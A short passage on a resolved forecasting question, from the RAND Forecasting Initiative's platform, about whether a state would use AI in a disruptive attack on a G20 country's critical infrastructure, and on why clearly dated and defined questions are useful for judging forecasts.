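Few forecasting questions about AI attacks have resolved. People on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's platform estimated the chance that a state would use AI in a disruptive attack on a G20 country's critical infrastructure. The final forecast in June 2026 was 4%, and no such attack happened. One question can't show whether 4% was right, but it had a date and a definition of what counted, which nearly all the historical forecasts lacked.
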